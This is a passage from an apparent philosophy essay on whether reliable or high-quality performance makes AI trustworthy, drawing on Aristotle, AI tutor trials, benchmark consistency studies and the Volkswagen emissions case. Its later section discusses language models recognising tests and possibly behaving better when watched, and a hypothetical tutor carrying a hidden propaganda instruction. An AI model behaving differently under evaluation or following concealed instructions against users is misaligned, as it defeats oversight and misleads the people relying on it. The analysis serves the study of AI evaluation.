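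Socrates argues in Plato's *Republic* that bandits who wronged one another could never accomplish anything together. If they succeed, they must have some justice among themselves, which keeps them from attacking each other while they attack their victims. On this view, the gang member has part of what makes a person trustworthy, but he shows it only to the gang. That would explain why calling him trustworthy seems partly right.

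For weapons, the best reply comes from the opening of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where Aristotle ranks the arts. Bridle making serves riding, and riding in war serves strategy, whose end is victory. Strategy serves politics, which aims at the human good and makes laws about what people should do and avoid. The ends of the higher arts matter more, because people pursue the lower ends for their sake. So a weapon can't be judged only by how well it does its work. If a sword kills well but the killing makes people's lives worse, it fails to serve the purpose that made it worth having.

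Baker's account of ergon limits how much this reply can show. In his example, a bridle maker's ergon is a bridle, because that is his end *as a bridle maker*. It isn't riding, even though bridles are for riding. By the same reasoning, a sword's ergon is not victory, still less the human good, so a good sword remains a good sword in an unjust war. The reply gives people a reason not to use the sword, but doesn't by itself show that it lacks aretē.

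People who practise the higher arts can still help decide which bridles are good. A strong, handsome bridle is bad if it cuts the horse's mouth, and the rider is the one to judge that, as the flute player is with flutes. Similarly, a general or government that rejects cluster shells because they leave duds is criticising the weapon itself as badly suited to purposes that weapons are supposed to serve.

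This works for a weapon whose design causes the harm, but not for a sword that cuts well in the hands of an aggressor. The sword cuts as any higher art requires, and the fault lies with whoever ordered the war. The same verdict seems right for the police officer's pistol and the robber's, since identical pistols have the same aretē. Aristotle's own limit applies to actions. He says that the names "theft" and "murder" already imply that the acts are bad, so nobody can do them well by choosing the right time or victim. A murder is therefore bad even if the murderer uses a very good sword.

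The argument from quality to trust therefore needs a different fourth premise. One possible revision is that a thing deserves trust for its work when it has the aretē to do that work well *and* the work serves an end worth serving. Under this premise, the murderer's sword no longer deserves trust. But aretē, like reliability, is then not enough for trustworthiness, and someone has to judge the ends. Aristotle gives that job to politics, and his scheme works well only if the people in charge of politics aim at the human good.

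Aristotle's scheme also assumes that somebody is using the instrument. In the *Politics* he imagines tools that could do their own work, such as a shuttle that weaves cloth or a plectrum that plays the lyre with no hand to guide it. Craftsmen would then need no assistants, he says, and masters would need no slaves. Such a plectrum would be doing the lyre player's work, so anyone deciding whether to trust it would have to choose between judging it by the standards for a player and the standards for a plectrum.

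## An AI tutor judged by the quality of its work

The AI tutor, a program that explains lessons and answers students' questions, is a modern counterpart to Aristotle's imaginary plectrum. Most AI tutors run on a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which learned to write fluent replies by training on huge amounts of text. If the argument from quality to trust works, an AI tutor deserves a student's trust when it tutors well.

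It seems better to define a tutor's work as students who learn, and can later solve similar problems on their own, than as correct solutions. The answer key at the back of a textbook gives correct solutions with almost perfect reliability, but nobody would call it a tutor. Treating the student as the work fits Baker's view that an ergon can be a product. If the ergon of shoemaking is a shoe, the ergon of tutoring might be a student who understands fractions.

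### Better practice, worse exams

An experiment at a high school in Turkey shows how little correct solutions can reflect learning. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested two tutors on nearly 1,000 students in the autumn of 2023 and reported the results in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024). The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the results in 2025. Both tutors used GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model.

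An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the four 90-minute sessions. The teacher first went over a topic the class had already covered. The students then practised on a set of problems, and finally took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems. The researchers assigned whole classes at random to one of three ways of practising:

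- The control classes used their textbooks and notes.
- Other classes had "GPT Base", which worked much like ChatGPT. Its instructions contained the problem and told it to help the student solve it.
- The rest had "GPT Tutor", whose instructions also contained the correct solution and advice from teachers about common mistakes. It was to give hints and never the full solution.

The scores below add each tutor's estimated effect to the control classes' average.

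| Practised with | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Textbook and notes | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% |
| GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48 per cent and lowered exam scores by 17 per cent. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores but made no measurable difference to exam scores. Anyone who judged the tutors by practice scores alone would have thought both were highly successful.

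A defender of the sufficiency claim can object that GPT Base was unreliable. The researchers asked it "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, and it was right only 51 per cent of the time. Perhaps the students did badly in the exam because they had learned its mistakes.

Bastani and colleagues compared problems that GPT Base often got wrong with problems it usually got right. Its reasoning errors lowered practice scores but had no detectable further effect on the matching exam problems, though its arithmetic errors may have done slightly more damage. For problems on which GPT Base made no errors, they estimated that it raised practice scores by about 36 percentage points and lowered exam scores by 3.5 points, a drop small enough to be chance. The evidence therefore doesn't show that a tool that made no errors would have harmed these students, but it gives no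 sign that one would have taught them anything.

The most likely explanation is that students used GPT Base as a "crutch". They most often just asked it for the answer. Students with GPT Tutor sent more messages, and over the four sessions they increasingly asked for help or tried their own answers.

The students also misjudged how the AI had affected their learning. Those with GPT Base didn't think they had learned less than the others, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better in the exam, when they hadn't. Socrates' advice to let the flute player judge the flute doesn't work for tutors, because students can't easily tell whether they are learning a subject they don't yet know.

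GPT-4 is now an old model, and current ones would seldom get high school problems wrong. That removes one fault of GPT Base but makes copying more tempting. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which combines results from many studies, found no significant difference in learning between students who used ChatGPT-4 and those who used the weaker ChatGPT-3.5. This doesn't prove that there is no difference, but it fits the idea that a model can get better at solving problems without its users learning more.

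### Two trials from 2026

Later experiments tested AI tutors in ordinary lessons over longer periods. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes how Google tested its own tutor, a feature of its Gemini chatbot called Guided Learning, in Sierra Leone. The trial involved 1,763 students in 48 maths classes at 12 junior secondary schools. In each grade at each school, half of the classes were to use the tutor in half of their maths lessons for eight weeks, with two students sharing a device. Their teachers set the objectives, wrote opening prompts for the tutor and led a discussion afterwards. The other teachers had the same training but taught as usual.

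An outside firm, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote and ran the tests. The classes with the tutor gained 0.258 standard deviations more than the others. A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread, and a gain of this size would take a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026), written for Google, equates this with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. That figure is uncertain because the 95 per cent confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.027 to 0.488, and at its lower end the same conversion gives two months or less.

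The tutor behaved as its designers hoped, asking a guiding question in 76 per cent of its messages and giving a direct solution in 2 per cent. But the trial tested a whole way of teaching, including the pair work and the discussions, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the software. Google and Fab AI call the teachers' contribution just as essential as the tutor.

Khan Academy's tutor, Khanmigo, also coaches students instead of giving them answers. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied it for two years in 18 middle schools in Tennessee, where randomly chosen groups of students used Khan Academy with Khanmigo in their daily remedial maths sessions. *One Click Away* reports much smaller gains of 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, or 0.14 for a full year of active participation. Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, writes in *What I found compelling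 in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy* that he wants to "anchor on" the larger number.

Neither number measures the tutor's effect alone, because both include everything else on Khan Academy. Oreopoulos and Low report that the gains resemble those from practising on the site without AI. One reason may be that students seldom used the tutor, and rarely had a real mathematical conversation with it when they did. Oreopoulos told the education news site Chalkbeat that Khanmigo was "ready to go" for a keen student, but that "most students don't use it that way".

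The table puts the results on one scale. The Turkish figures come from dividing the exam effects by the spread of scores in the control classes.

| Trial | Effect in standard deviations | Where a student from the 50th percentile would end up |
|---|---:|---:|
| Turkey, GPT Base | −0.19 | 42nd |
| Turkey, GPT Tutor | −0.01 | 49th |
| Sierra Leone, Gemini | +0.26 | 60th |
| Tennessee, Khanmigo | +0.06 to +0.08 | 52nd or 53rd |

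These figures can't be used to rank the products, because the studies had such different students, tests and lengths. They do suggest that withholding answers isn't enough to make a tutor good. GPT Tutor, Gemini and Khanmigo all withheld answers, but the gain was substantial only in Sierra Leone, where teachers built whole lessons around the tutor.

As with the program that found only rare tumours, we have to decide what kind of thing Khanmigo is before we can judge whether it was a poor tutor or a good one that few students used. Aristotle allowed that a doctor can give excellent treatment to a patient who won't recover, and a tutor with an unwilling student seems to deserve the same allowance. But we would blame a human tutor who sat in silence until the student spoke, since persuading a bored 12-year-old to start is a large part of the job. If Khanmigo is more like a dictionary, nobody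 would blame it for going unused.

### A seal of excellence

Gounaris and colleagues propose judging AI by Aristotelian standards, and they use an AI tutor as their example. They start from what AI researchers call the value-loading problem. Designers can try to give a machine moral principles in advance, but they can't foresee every situation, and the principles may conflict. They suggest judging the machine from outside instead, by what it achieves over its working life. A "virtuous" system, in their sense, achieves its own goal and contributes to a wider social one. A tutor's own goal might be to mentor students, and its social goal to promote learning and research.

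The combination of goals comes from the philosopher Michael Sandel's reading of Aristotle. If the best flute goes to the best flute player, the flute serves its purpose, the player is fulfilled, and the community hears good music.

They think how far this approach can go depends on how dangerous the system is. Using the risk levels of the EU's AI Act, they ask whether standards of virtue can guide a system's design and training, whether people can judge its operation by them afterwards, and whether people can judge its use by them.

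| Risk level | Guide design and training? | Judge operation? | Judge use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | No | Probably yes | Yes |
| Medium | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Low | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Their reason for answering "no" is clearest in border control. Prudence and responsibility towards citizens might favour keeping asylum seekers out, while compassion and respect for human dignity favour letting them in. Aristotle would leave the decision to someone with practical wisdom (*phronēsis*), the ability to see what matters most in a particular case. In Gounaris and colleagues' view, AI systems either lack this ability or can't be shown to have it. They add that a machine can't take responsibility for a mistake, and that one with finite rules or training examples will treat an unusual case rigidly when fairness requires an exception. People also take a lifetime to acquire practical wisdom, and nobody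 would accept a border system that was still learning it on real refugees. The designers of high-risk systems therefore have to decide the systems' purpose and moral limits beforehand.

They propose awarding a "Seal of Excellence" to systems that do well in evaluations. The name comes from a certificate that the European Commission gives to good funding proposals. They compare the seal with the Dickin Medal, a British award for animals that serve in wars, and with the honours for Diesel, a French police dog who died in an anti-terror operation in 2015. The seal is also meant to influence users, who might consciously take a certified system as a role model or slowly pick up good habits from dealing with it every day.

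The tutoring trials suggest that such a seal could not be based on practice scores, because GPT Base would pass. Evaluators would need something like the Sierra Leonean trial, with tests that students take without the tutor. They would also have to decide how to handle updates, since Google switched its tutor to a newer model about six weeks into that trial.

Even with good evidence, the goals of raising average progress and promoting equality can conflict. In Sierra Leone, students who were already good at maths gained most from the tutor. Google and Fab AI estimate that a student who started one standard deviation above the average gained about 0.45 standard deviations, while a student who started one below gained about 0.06. The tutor taught maths but also widened the gap between strong and weak students. Whether it deserves the seal depends on how much equality matters compared with average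 progress. Gounaris and colleagues say that dilemmas about which principle comes first do not typically arise with low-risk systems, but this one arises with a maths program.

It is unclear which row of their table a tutor belongs in. They offer it as an example of a system that standards of virtue can guide, but they also list education among the high-risk areas and discuss the tutor there. The right row may depend on whether the program only helps with homework or grades students, since grading mistakes could deprive a student of a university place. Schools might easily start using a homework tutor for grading, because a program that has tracked a student's practice all year is well placed to suggest a grade.

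The "probably yes" for high-risk systems raises another problem. Gounaris and colleagues would have evaluators check an asylum system for fairness, reasons for each rejection, a right of appeal and regular error reports. These requirements are sensible but close to what the EU's guidelines already demand. If evaluators can state them clearly enough to judge a finished system, designers could presumably aim at them from the start. The Aristotelian vocabulary seems to add most for systems with the fewest legal requirements, such as the homework tutor.

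### Can a tutor be virtuous?

The philosophers Mihaela Constantinescu and Roger Crisp (2022) argue that an AI system can behave virtuously but can't be virtuous. A passer-by might push a child out of the path of a car, or a stone rolling down a hillside might happen to do the same. Constantinescu and Crisp accept that a robot with the general aim of protecting children acts more like the passer-by than like the stone. But for Aristotle, a virtuous person does the right thing with the right feelings, for the right reasons, with a sense of the particular circumstances and from a settled character. They think present and near-future machines have no feelings, decide by calculation and lack the motivation that makes an action an expression of virtue.

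GPT Tutor was instructed to be encouraging and to let students know that they could solve the problem. A good human tutor says much the same thing, but usually because she has watched the student and believes it. GPT Tutor was to say it to every student, so students learned nothing about their own ability from hearing it.

Yet the problem here may be a lack of accuracy rather than of motive. A program that judged each student's ability well and encouraged them accordingly would give them real information, even if it didn't care about them. If teaching is a craft, Aristotle's remark about shoes and other products applies, and a student who understands fractions is no worse educated because the tutor had no feelings. Constantinescu and Crisp show that it would be a mistake to call an AI tutor virtuous in the full sense, but not that a tutor must be virtuous in that sense to be trusted to teach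 fractions.

In *Virtues for AI*, Ohlhorst avoids the dispute by looking for virtues that suit machines. He defines a virtue broadly, as an excellent disposition, and sorts virtues in three ways. The first is by area, which may be morality, knowledge, art or practical purpose. The second is by why they count as excellent, which theories explain differently, for example by saying that they fulfill the thing's capacities or benefit a community. The third is by how they work. "Responsibilist" virtues depend on good motives, while "reliabilist" virtues consist in dependably producing something good, as an archer's skill dependably produces hits.

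Ohlhorst thinks that existing AI systems have at best reliabilist virtues for narrow purposes, which he compares to the virtues "of a knife" rather than "of a knight". So an AI system can be trustworthy only for a particular domain. Someone could trust an AI maths tutor to teach maths without trusting it with anything else. Ohlhorst was writing about early chatbots, and his judgement that such models cannot really solve problems is out of date.

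His account also handles a case that was a problem for the obligation account, the mammography program that happens to be good at spotting heart disease. He imagines an AI system that would be excellent at classifying minerals, although nobody thinks of using it for that. The system would still have the virtue, because virtues of this kind depend on what a thing can do and not on its history.

Ohlhorst also adopts the epistemologist Ernest Sosa's condition that success should come *from* the skill. If a gust of wind blows an archer's bad shot into the bullseye, the archer has hit the target without showing any competence. Similarly, a tutor's class may do well because the students were bright or the teacher was good, so researchers run randomised trials to find out whether the tutor made the difference. The evidence from Tennessee indicates that Khanmigo's students improved, but it is doubtful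 whether Khanmigo was the cause.

A defender of the sufficiency claim should welcome this account, since a reliabilist virtue is reliability at producing something good. GPT Base then fails because it doesn't reliably produce learning, and the defender doesn't need to mention quality separately. But as with the two potters, choosing what to count still requires a judgment about quality. An engineer who only needs the answer to an equation could find GPT Base's successors excellent, while a teacher who wants a class to learn would find them useless or harmful.

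### Who decides what a tutor is for

The students in Turkey wanted the tutor to give them answers, because they had problems to solve and their practice scores counted towards their grades. GPT Base did what they asked, but GPT Tutor served the school's purpose instead. Its instructions were to provide the full solution "in no circumstances" and to ignore any request to override them. Most people would say the school was right, because the students would be better off if they learned some mathematics. But that is a judgement about what is good for students, and we could not have reached it by measuring how well either tutor performed.

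Ober and Tasioulas (2024), in *AI Ethics with Aristotle*, think that judgements like this should always belong to people. They describe AI systems as "intelligent tools", which people use only after settling on moral ends and acceptable means. A machine can pursue a goal very effectively, but in their view it can't judge whether the goal is worth pursuing. They draw a warning from Aristotle's attempt to justify slavery, for which he had to imagine people intelligent enough to carry out complicated tasks but unable to choose good ends, though no such people existed. They argue that if engineers ever built machines with human powers of reason, using them as tools would repeat his mistake.

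The lessons in Sierra Leone come close to what Ober and Tasioulas recommend. Teachers chose the objectives and adapted the activities, and the software helped students work towards those objectives. Ober and Tasioulas also want AI to support valuable human work and not systematically replace it, since people find achievement and friendship in their work. A tutor that replaced teachers might therefore be a bad choice, even if every student learned more.

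"People should set the ends" is only a partial answer, however, because people disagree about what those ends should be. A student may want to finish by dinner time, the school may want good exam results, the company may want its contract renewed, and the government may want loyal citizens. By "people", Ober and Tasioulas mean citizens of a democracy who pursue their common good, but many schools are in countries that are not democracies.

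Gounaris and colleagues mention that someone could misuse an AI tutor to spread propaganda. The argument from quality easily covers some versions of this. If a history tutor convinces students that a massacre never happened, it has done a tutor's work badly, because it hasn't taught them history, however firmly they believe it. A tutor that teaches its subject very well but also does something else is a harder case.

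Suppose two countries give their schools the same maths tutor, and it raises scores by 0.26 standard deviations in both. In one country, the government has added a hidden instruction for the tutor to set word problems in which members of an unpopular minority hoard grain or cheat at market, and to ask students to calculate how much everyone else has lost. The calculations are all correct. Hiding such an instruction needs no new technology, since the students in Turkey never saw the instructions that made GPT Tutor better than GPT Base.

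Here the tutors have the same function and teach maths equally reliably and equally well, but only one of them deserves a family's trust. So if a tutor's work is to teach maths, doing that work well, like doing it reliably, is not enough to make the tutor trustworthy.

Ohlhorst and the defenders of the obligation account could say that the second tutor is trustworthy to teach maths and untrustworthy in other ways. That answer would work if children could learn the maths without absorbing the rest. But they are likely to stop checking a tutor that is always right about fractions, and would then absorb its portrayal of their neighbours. Better teaching therefore makes the hidden instruction more dangerous, and it is hard to see how a quality that makes the propaganda more effective could also earn the tutor their trust.

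One can reply instead that a tutor's job is to educate people to reason and judge for themselves, not just to teach them maths, and that a tutor that teaches contempt along with percentages does this job worse. This is more convincing than the corresponding reply about the television, because people held this view of education long before AI tutors existed and didn't invent it to deal with an awkward case. It also agrees with Ober and Tasioulas, who think that human beings flourish by using reason together. But the government will say that it too wants educated people, and that its word problems teach patriotism. To reject that claim, one has to argue that contempt for a minority is bad for children and unjust to the minority, so judging the tutor by the quality of its work gives the right verdict only if one also relies on ethics.

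Gounaris and colleagues would put much of the blame on how the government uses the tutor, which is why they want virtuous users as well as virtuous machines. But the government chooses how schools use the tutor, and the children have little say. A seal of excellence could make things worse for them. The tutor could legitimately earn the seal in a trial that measured only maths, and the seal is supposed to encourage users to see a certified system as a role model. A propagandist would also rely on students gradually picking up habits from the tutor, as Gounaris and colleagues hope they will from a good one.

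A maths test wouldn't detect the difference between the two tutors. Someone would have to read the hidden instructions or a good sample of what the tutor wrote. Google recorded and analysed all 113,344 messages between students and its tutor in Sierra Leone. A similar analysis could find the references to grain hoarders if the analysts were looking for them, but in the second country the analysts might work for the government that put those references there.

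## Language models that perform well on tests

In one day, the same person may use a general-purpose language model to draft a contract, find a bug in a program and ask about a rash. People judge these models largely by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and the leading models now do extremely well on many of them. It is less clear what a high score shows about a model that has so many other uses and may be able to detect when someone is testing it. Similarly, a maths test can't show what else a tutor teaches.

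### Right once and right every time

A benchmark score usually gives the share of questions that a model answers correctly on a single try. In *Humanity’s First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google studied how consistently the best models answer correctly. They wrote 544 questions that people find easy. One shows coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, the questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three variations in wording, objects or layout.

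The best five of the 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8 per cent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all variations of a question. The top model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4 per cent on this stricter measure. Nearly three quarters of all wrong answers were to questions about what was in a picture, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with these than with text questions.

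These failure rates are probably higher than they would be for easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and if reviewers thought that such a mistake would look absurd. But the results do show that success at something hard is poor evidence of success at something easy. Kelly and colleagues point out that AI has also helped to make formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids. We would expect a human mathematician who did that to be able to count mugs.

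Small failure rates matter more when a model works through a long task by itself. Suppose each step succeeds 97 per cent of the time, the steps are independent, and a single mistake ruins the task. The chance of completing a 50-step task is then 0.97^50, or about 22 per cent.

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 97% | 74% | 22% | 0.2% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
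| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

In real tasks, a mistake often doesn't lead to failure, because the model can detect and correct it. If a model corrected nine mistakes out of ten, its failure rate per step would drop from 3 per cent to 0.3 per cent, and its chance of completing 50 steps would rise to 86 per cent.

Mistakes are not independent either. *EarthRecord* (2026) asked each model 226 questions, three times each, about how land has changed over four decades of satellite images. The last column of the table shows how often a model would have been right all three times if its chance of success had been the same on every question.

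| Model | Right on average | Right all three times | Right all three times if every question were equally hard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89% | 85% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 87% | 81% | 66% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 84% | 81% | 59% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 62% | 41% | 24% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 40% | 19% | 7% |

Every model did better than the last column predicts, because its mistakes clustered on particular questions. So in a batch of 50-step tasks, more than 22 per cent may finish without a mistake, but tasks that contain a step the model can't do will fail on every rerun.

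The table also shows that models can rank differently on average success and consistency. Sonnet 5.5 was right more often overall, but GPT-6.1 Sol was right all three times on one more question than Sonnet was. GPT-6.1 Sol was also wrong all three times on 31 questions, compared with 15 for Sonnet, so repeating a question would expose few of its mistakes. But a user who learned which kinds of question it always gets wrong could avoid them, much as the radiologist learned which tumours her software tended to miss.

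None of this counts against the claim that reliable performance is enough to make a technology trustworthy. Engineers don't mean a single-try average when they talk about reliability, and a defender of the claim can say that a model with a 97 per cent average isn't reliable enough for a 50-step task.

### Answering without knowing

An average score also doesn't show whether a model guesses when it can't reliably answer a question. Suppose two models can each reliably answer 900 out of 1,000 questions. The first guesses at the other 100 and gets 10 right by luck. The second responds "I don't know" to 95 of them and guesses wrongly on the other five. A benchmark that counts only correct answers ranks the first model higher, by 910 to 900. But 9 per cent of the first model's answers are false, compared with about half a per cent of the second's.

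Which model is more reliable depends on the required function. In a pub quiz, where a wrong answer does no harm, the first model is better. Someone checking whether two medicines are safe together would want the second, because they would ask a pharmacist if the model answered "I don't know" but not if it guessed confidently. Developers who choose models by the first kind of score will tend to get models that guess, even if most of their customers need the second kind of model.

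### Pritchard's parachute

In *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, the philosopher Pritchard (2026) accepts that language models are generally accurate but denies that they deserve trust as sources of information. His argument directly challenges the claim that reliable performance is enough to make a technology trustworthy.

Pritchard begins with the kind of trust that people place in each other. To deserve it, he thinks, an informant must at least believe the information they give. He borrows the philosopher Jennifer Lackey's example of a creationist whose job is to teach evolution, and who teaches it very well. Her pupils can rely on what she tells them, but Pritchard expects that they would feel betrayed if they learned she didn't believe it. A language model fails this condition in another way. In his view it is more like a thermometer than a liar, because it imitates human reasoning without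 understanding the words, and so neither believes nor disbelieves what it writes.

That leaves the trust people place in objects, which Pritchard thinks requires *safety*. An outcome is safe if it could not easily have failed to happen. Someone dangling from a penthouse balcony who hasn't fallen has been lucky, since a slip of the hand would be enough. His main example is a parachute that opens 99 per cent of the time but has a design flaw that makes it nearly fail on every jump. It is statistically reliable, but he thinks nobody should trust it. He thinks language models have the same problem. They usually produce accurate answers, but they also make things up, including sources that don't exist, and readily withdraw a false answer when a user objects. Pritchard takes this as a sign of what the historian Johan Fredrikzon calls "epistemic indifference", meaning that the model produces truths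 by default but has no concern for truth, so even a correct answer could easily have been wrong.

The parachute example is persuasive partly because one failure in 100 jumps would be an appalling rate for a parachute. A defender of the sufficiency claim can agree that nobody should trust it and say that it isn't reliable enough. If it opened 999,999 times in a million, in all weather and for jumpers of every weight, it would be hard to say what "nearly fails" meant. An engineer who heard that a parachute nearly failed on every jump would expect it to fail outright with a little more damp or a slightly heavier jumper. The flaw would then be ordinary unreliability under conditions slightly different from those of the test.

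Pritchard's lottery example is harder to explain away. Someone who believes their ticket has lost, just because the odds are so long, is almost certainly right. But Pritchard says they don't know it, whereas someone who reads the result in a respected newspaper does. Suppose one ticket in 45 million wins, and the newspaper misprints one result in 100,000. The belief based on the odds is then much more likely to be true, yet most people would agree with Pritchard that only the belief based on the newspaper is knowledge. So knowledge seems to need something other than a high probability of being right.

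It doesn't follow that trustworthiness needs the same thing. If a model gave one wrong answer in a million, at random, and a carefully edited reference book had one error in every thousand entries, a hospital that looked up a million doses would get about one wrong dose from the model and about 1,000 from the book. If those rates held for the hospital's questions, it ought to use the model, even if each of the model's correct answers had a tiny chance of having been wrong. Pritchard allows that developers may one day produce AI that deserves the trust people place in objects. He could answer that a model this accurate couldn't easily be wrong, and so would be safe. But if a low enough error rate makes a model safe, safety is not so different from reliability.

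Pritchard's argument is stronger for actual models, because nobody has measured their error rates over every condition in which people use them. The variations in *Humanity's First Exam* come close to a test of safety. If a model answers one version of a question correctly and gets the next one wrong because someone has moved an object, its first answer was fragile in the way that worries him. Some of his other evidence is weaker. He claims that tiny changes to an image can cause a system to make mistakes, but his source dates from 2019. A model that withdraws a false answer as soon as someone complains may be indifferent to the truth, but giving up true answers just as easily would be better evidence of indifference.

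Pritchard says that users can gain knowledge from language models if they have independent support for what the model produces. Mathematics now provides a good example. When a model writes a proof in a formal language, a separate program can check every step, and a false theorem could not easily pass. A mathematician can then know that the theorem is true without trusting the model. Few of the questions people ask can be checked by a program like this.

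### Cars that recognised the test

All of these measurements rely on a system behaving the same way during a test as it does at other times. Volkswagen's diesel cars are a well-known exception. In 2013 researchers from West Virginia University drove two of them around California with measuring equipment. On the road, one car emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times. These gases irritate the lungs and help to form smog. Both cars had met the limit in the laboratory, where a car stays in place while its wheels turn on rollers. The cars' software could recognise an official test, partly because the steering wheel hardly moves during one.

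The bomblets that failed in Lebanon had also done well in tests, but nobody had designed them to detect a test. Volkswagen's engineers designed the car to detect the laboratory test and run cleaner during it, so repeating that test, however many times, would never have exposed the difference or given better evidence about emissions on the road.

The cars need not refute the sufficiency claim, even though they passed every official test and did not deserve trust. Passing a test reliably is different from keeping emissions low reliably. If the required function was to stay under the limit on ordinary roads, as the limit intended, the cars failed at it almost all the time. Two car models with equally good laboratory results would not be equally reliable if only one was clean on the road. Volkswagen had arranged for regulators to measure reliability under the wrong conditions.

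The cars started on cold mornings and got their owners to work, so a driver who cared only about that could have called them trustworthy. People who breathed the exhaust had more reason to complain, as did buyers who had paid for a clean diesel and could not check whether they had one.

### Models that recognise tests

While working through a task, language models sometimes write that the situation looks like a test. Developers have reported such remarks in the system cards they publish with new models, and outside testers have reported them too. Unlike the cars, the models don't need an engineer to program them to detect tests. They have learned from text that includes material on how people test AI, and a test scenario may contain clues such as an implausibly convenient password or a company with no history.

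A remark of this kind doesn't show that the test changed the model's behavior. The model may behave as it would have anyway, or better, as the cars did, or worse, for instance if it takes the situation for a game in which nobody can get hurt. A model that writes nothing about being tested may still have recognized the clues.

Some simple algebra shows how much trouble the second possibility could cause. Let *e* be a model's rate of serious misbehaviour when it doesn't recognise a test, and *r* the share of tests it recognises. If it behaves perfectly whenever it recognises one, then:

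measured rate = (1 − *r*) × *e*

If *e* is 5 per cent and *r* is 80 per cent, testers would measure a misbehaviour rate of 1 per cent. If a later version recognised 95 per cent of tests, they would measure 0.25 per cent. They might conclude that the model had improved fourfold, even though it still misbehaved 5 per cent of the time when people used it for real work.

Much like the West Virginia researchers, testers can take measurements where people actually use the system. They can build test cases from real tasks or, if users agree, examine a sample of real conversations. They can also look inside a model for signs that it is treating a situation as a test, and see whether suppressing those signs changes its behavior. These methods are less tidy than a benchmark, and a rare but disastrous action may never appear in a sample of ordinary use.

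A model that behaves well only in tests is unreliable, even if the testers haven't found out yet, so it is no more a counterexample to the sufficiency claim than the cars were. But such systems do undermine the inference from test results to reliability. A large enough sample and realistic conditions justify that inference for a pump, but if a system can respond to the test itself, we also need a reason to think that being tested doesn't change its behavior. That reason has to come from something other than the test scores, such as knowledge of how the system works or the honesty of the company that made it. Customers who can't examine the system themselves have to trust someone who can.

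### Reliable AI and nothing more

Reliability is hard enough to establish, so perhaps companies and governments should aim for that and stop talking about trustworthy AI. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, argued this against the EU expert group, whose guidelines apply the word "trustworthy" to both the technology and the people behind it. He accepts that people can be confident in AI, think it competent and be vulnerable to what it does. But like Hatherley, he argues that they can't trust it, because it has no goodwill and nobody can sensibly hold it responsible or accuse it of betrayal.

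Ryan discusses an example from the philosopher Herman Tavani, who imagines a self-driving car with a robot chauffeur called Johnny-Bot. Tavani's wife needs to get to hospital, so he tells Johnny-Bot to go through a red light, but it refuses. Tavani feels let down, but concedes that calling this betrayal would be unfair, since the robot's program left it no choice.

This argument is much like the one about toasters, and Nickel's and Nguyen's replies apply here too. Kelp and Simion add that anyone who makes this argument has to explain why so many people believe they trust their cars. Ryan's explanation is that people tend to treat machines as human. This fits chatbots well but not cars, since a driver who trusts a well-maintained car is unlikely to think of it as a person.

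Ryan's more practical worry is that calling AI trustworthy lets its makers escape responsibility. If a self-driving car crashes because its software made a bad decision, he says, it would be absurd for the manufacturer to disclaim responsibility on the grounds that the car had decided for itself. He would say that people who use eBay rely on its algorithms and trust the company. This distinction between relying on a technology and trusting its maker is useful, but calling the technology trustworthy doesn't seem to threaten it. People can call a bridge trustworthy and still sue the builder when it collapses. The risk is probably greater with a chatbot, because apologies from the product encourage users to forgive it and overlook the company that sold it.

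Ryan limited his conclusion to "narrow" AI, which performs specific tasks, because he regarded general AI as speculative in 2020. A model that writes contracts and discusses rashes is not narrow in that sense, so his conclusion may not apply to it. Such a model may still lack feelings and responsibility, but that needs a separate argument.

If reliability is the goal, a system can help its users by giving each answer a probability of being right. These probabilities are useful only if they are well calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 80 per cent of the answers marked "80 per cent" are correct. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong. Without probabilities, a user must check every answer or risk relying on a wrong one. But suppose the model accurately marks 800 answers as 99 per cent likely to be right and the other 200 as 79 per cent likely. The first group then contains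 about 8 mistakes and the second about 42, so the user can catch more than four fifths of the mistakes by checking a fifth of the answers.

Scores like these suit questions with a correct answer, such as whether a scan shows a tumour. It isn't clear what "79 per cent" would mean for a letter of condolence or advice about whether to leave a job. The scores also wouldn't protect users from a system that serves someone else's ends. The tutor with the hidden instruction could truthfully mark every calculation as 100 per cent certain while still following that instruction.

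The philosopher Nicholas Carroll has a different reason for preferring machines that are merely reliable. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, his *Artificial Goodwill and Human Vulnerability* accepts that engineers might one day build AI with something like goodwill, but argues that they shouldn't, because anything that has goodwill can lose it. For example, an artificial nanny that looked after a child out of friendly feeling might suddenly come to hate people, and the family would be betrayed. A nanny that was merely reliable, like a bookshelf, could malfunction but couldn't betray them.

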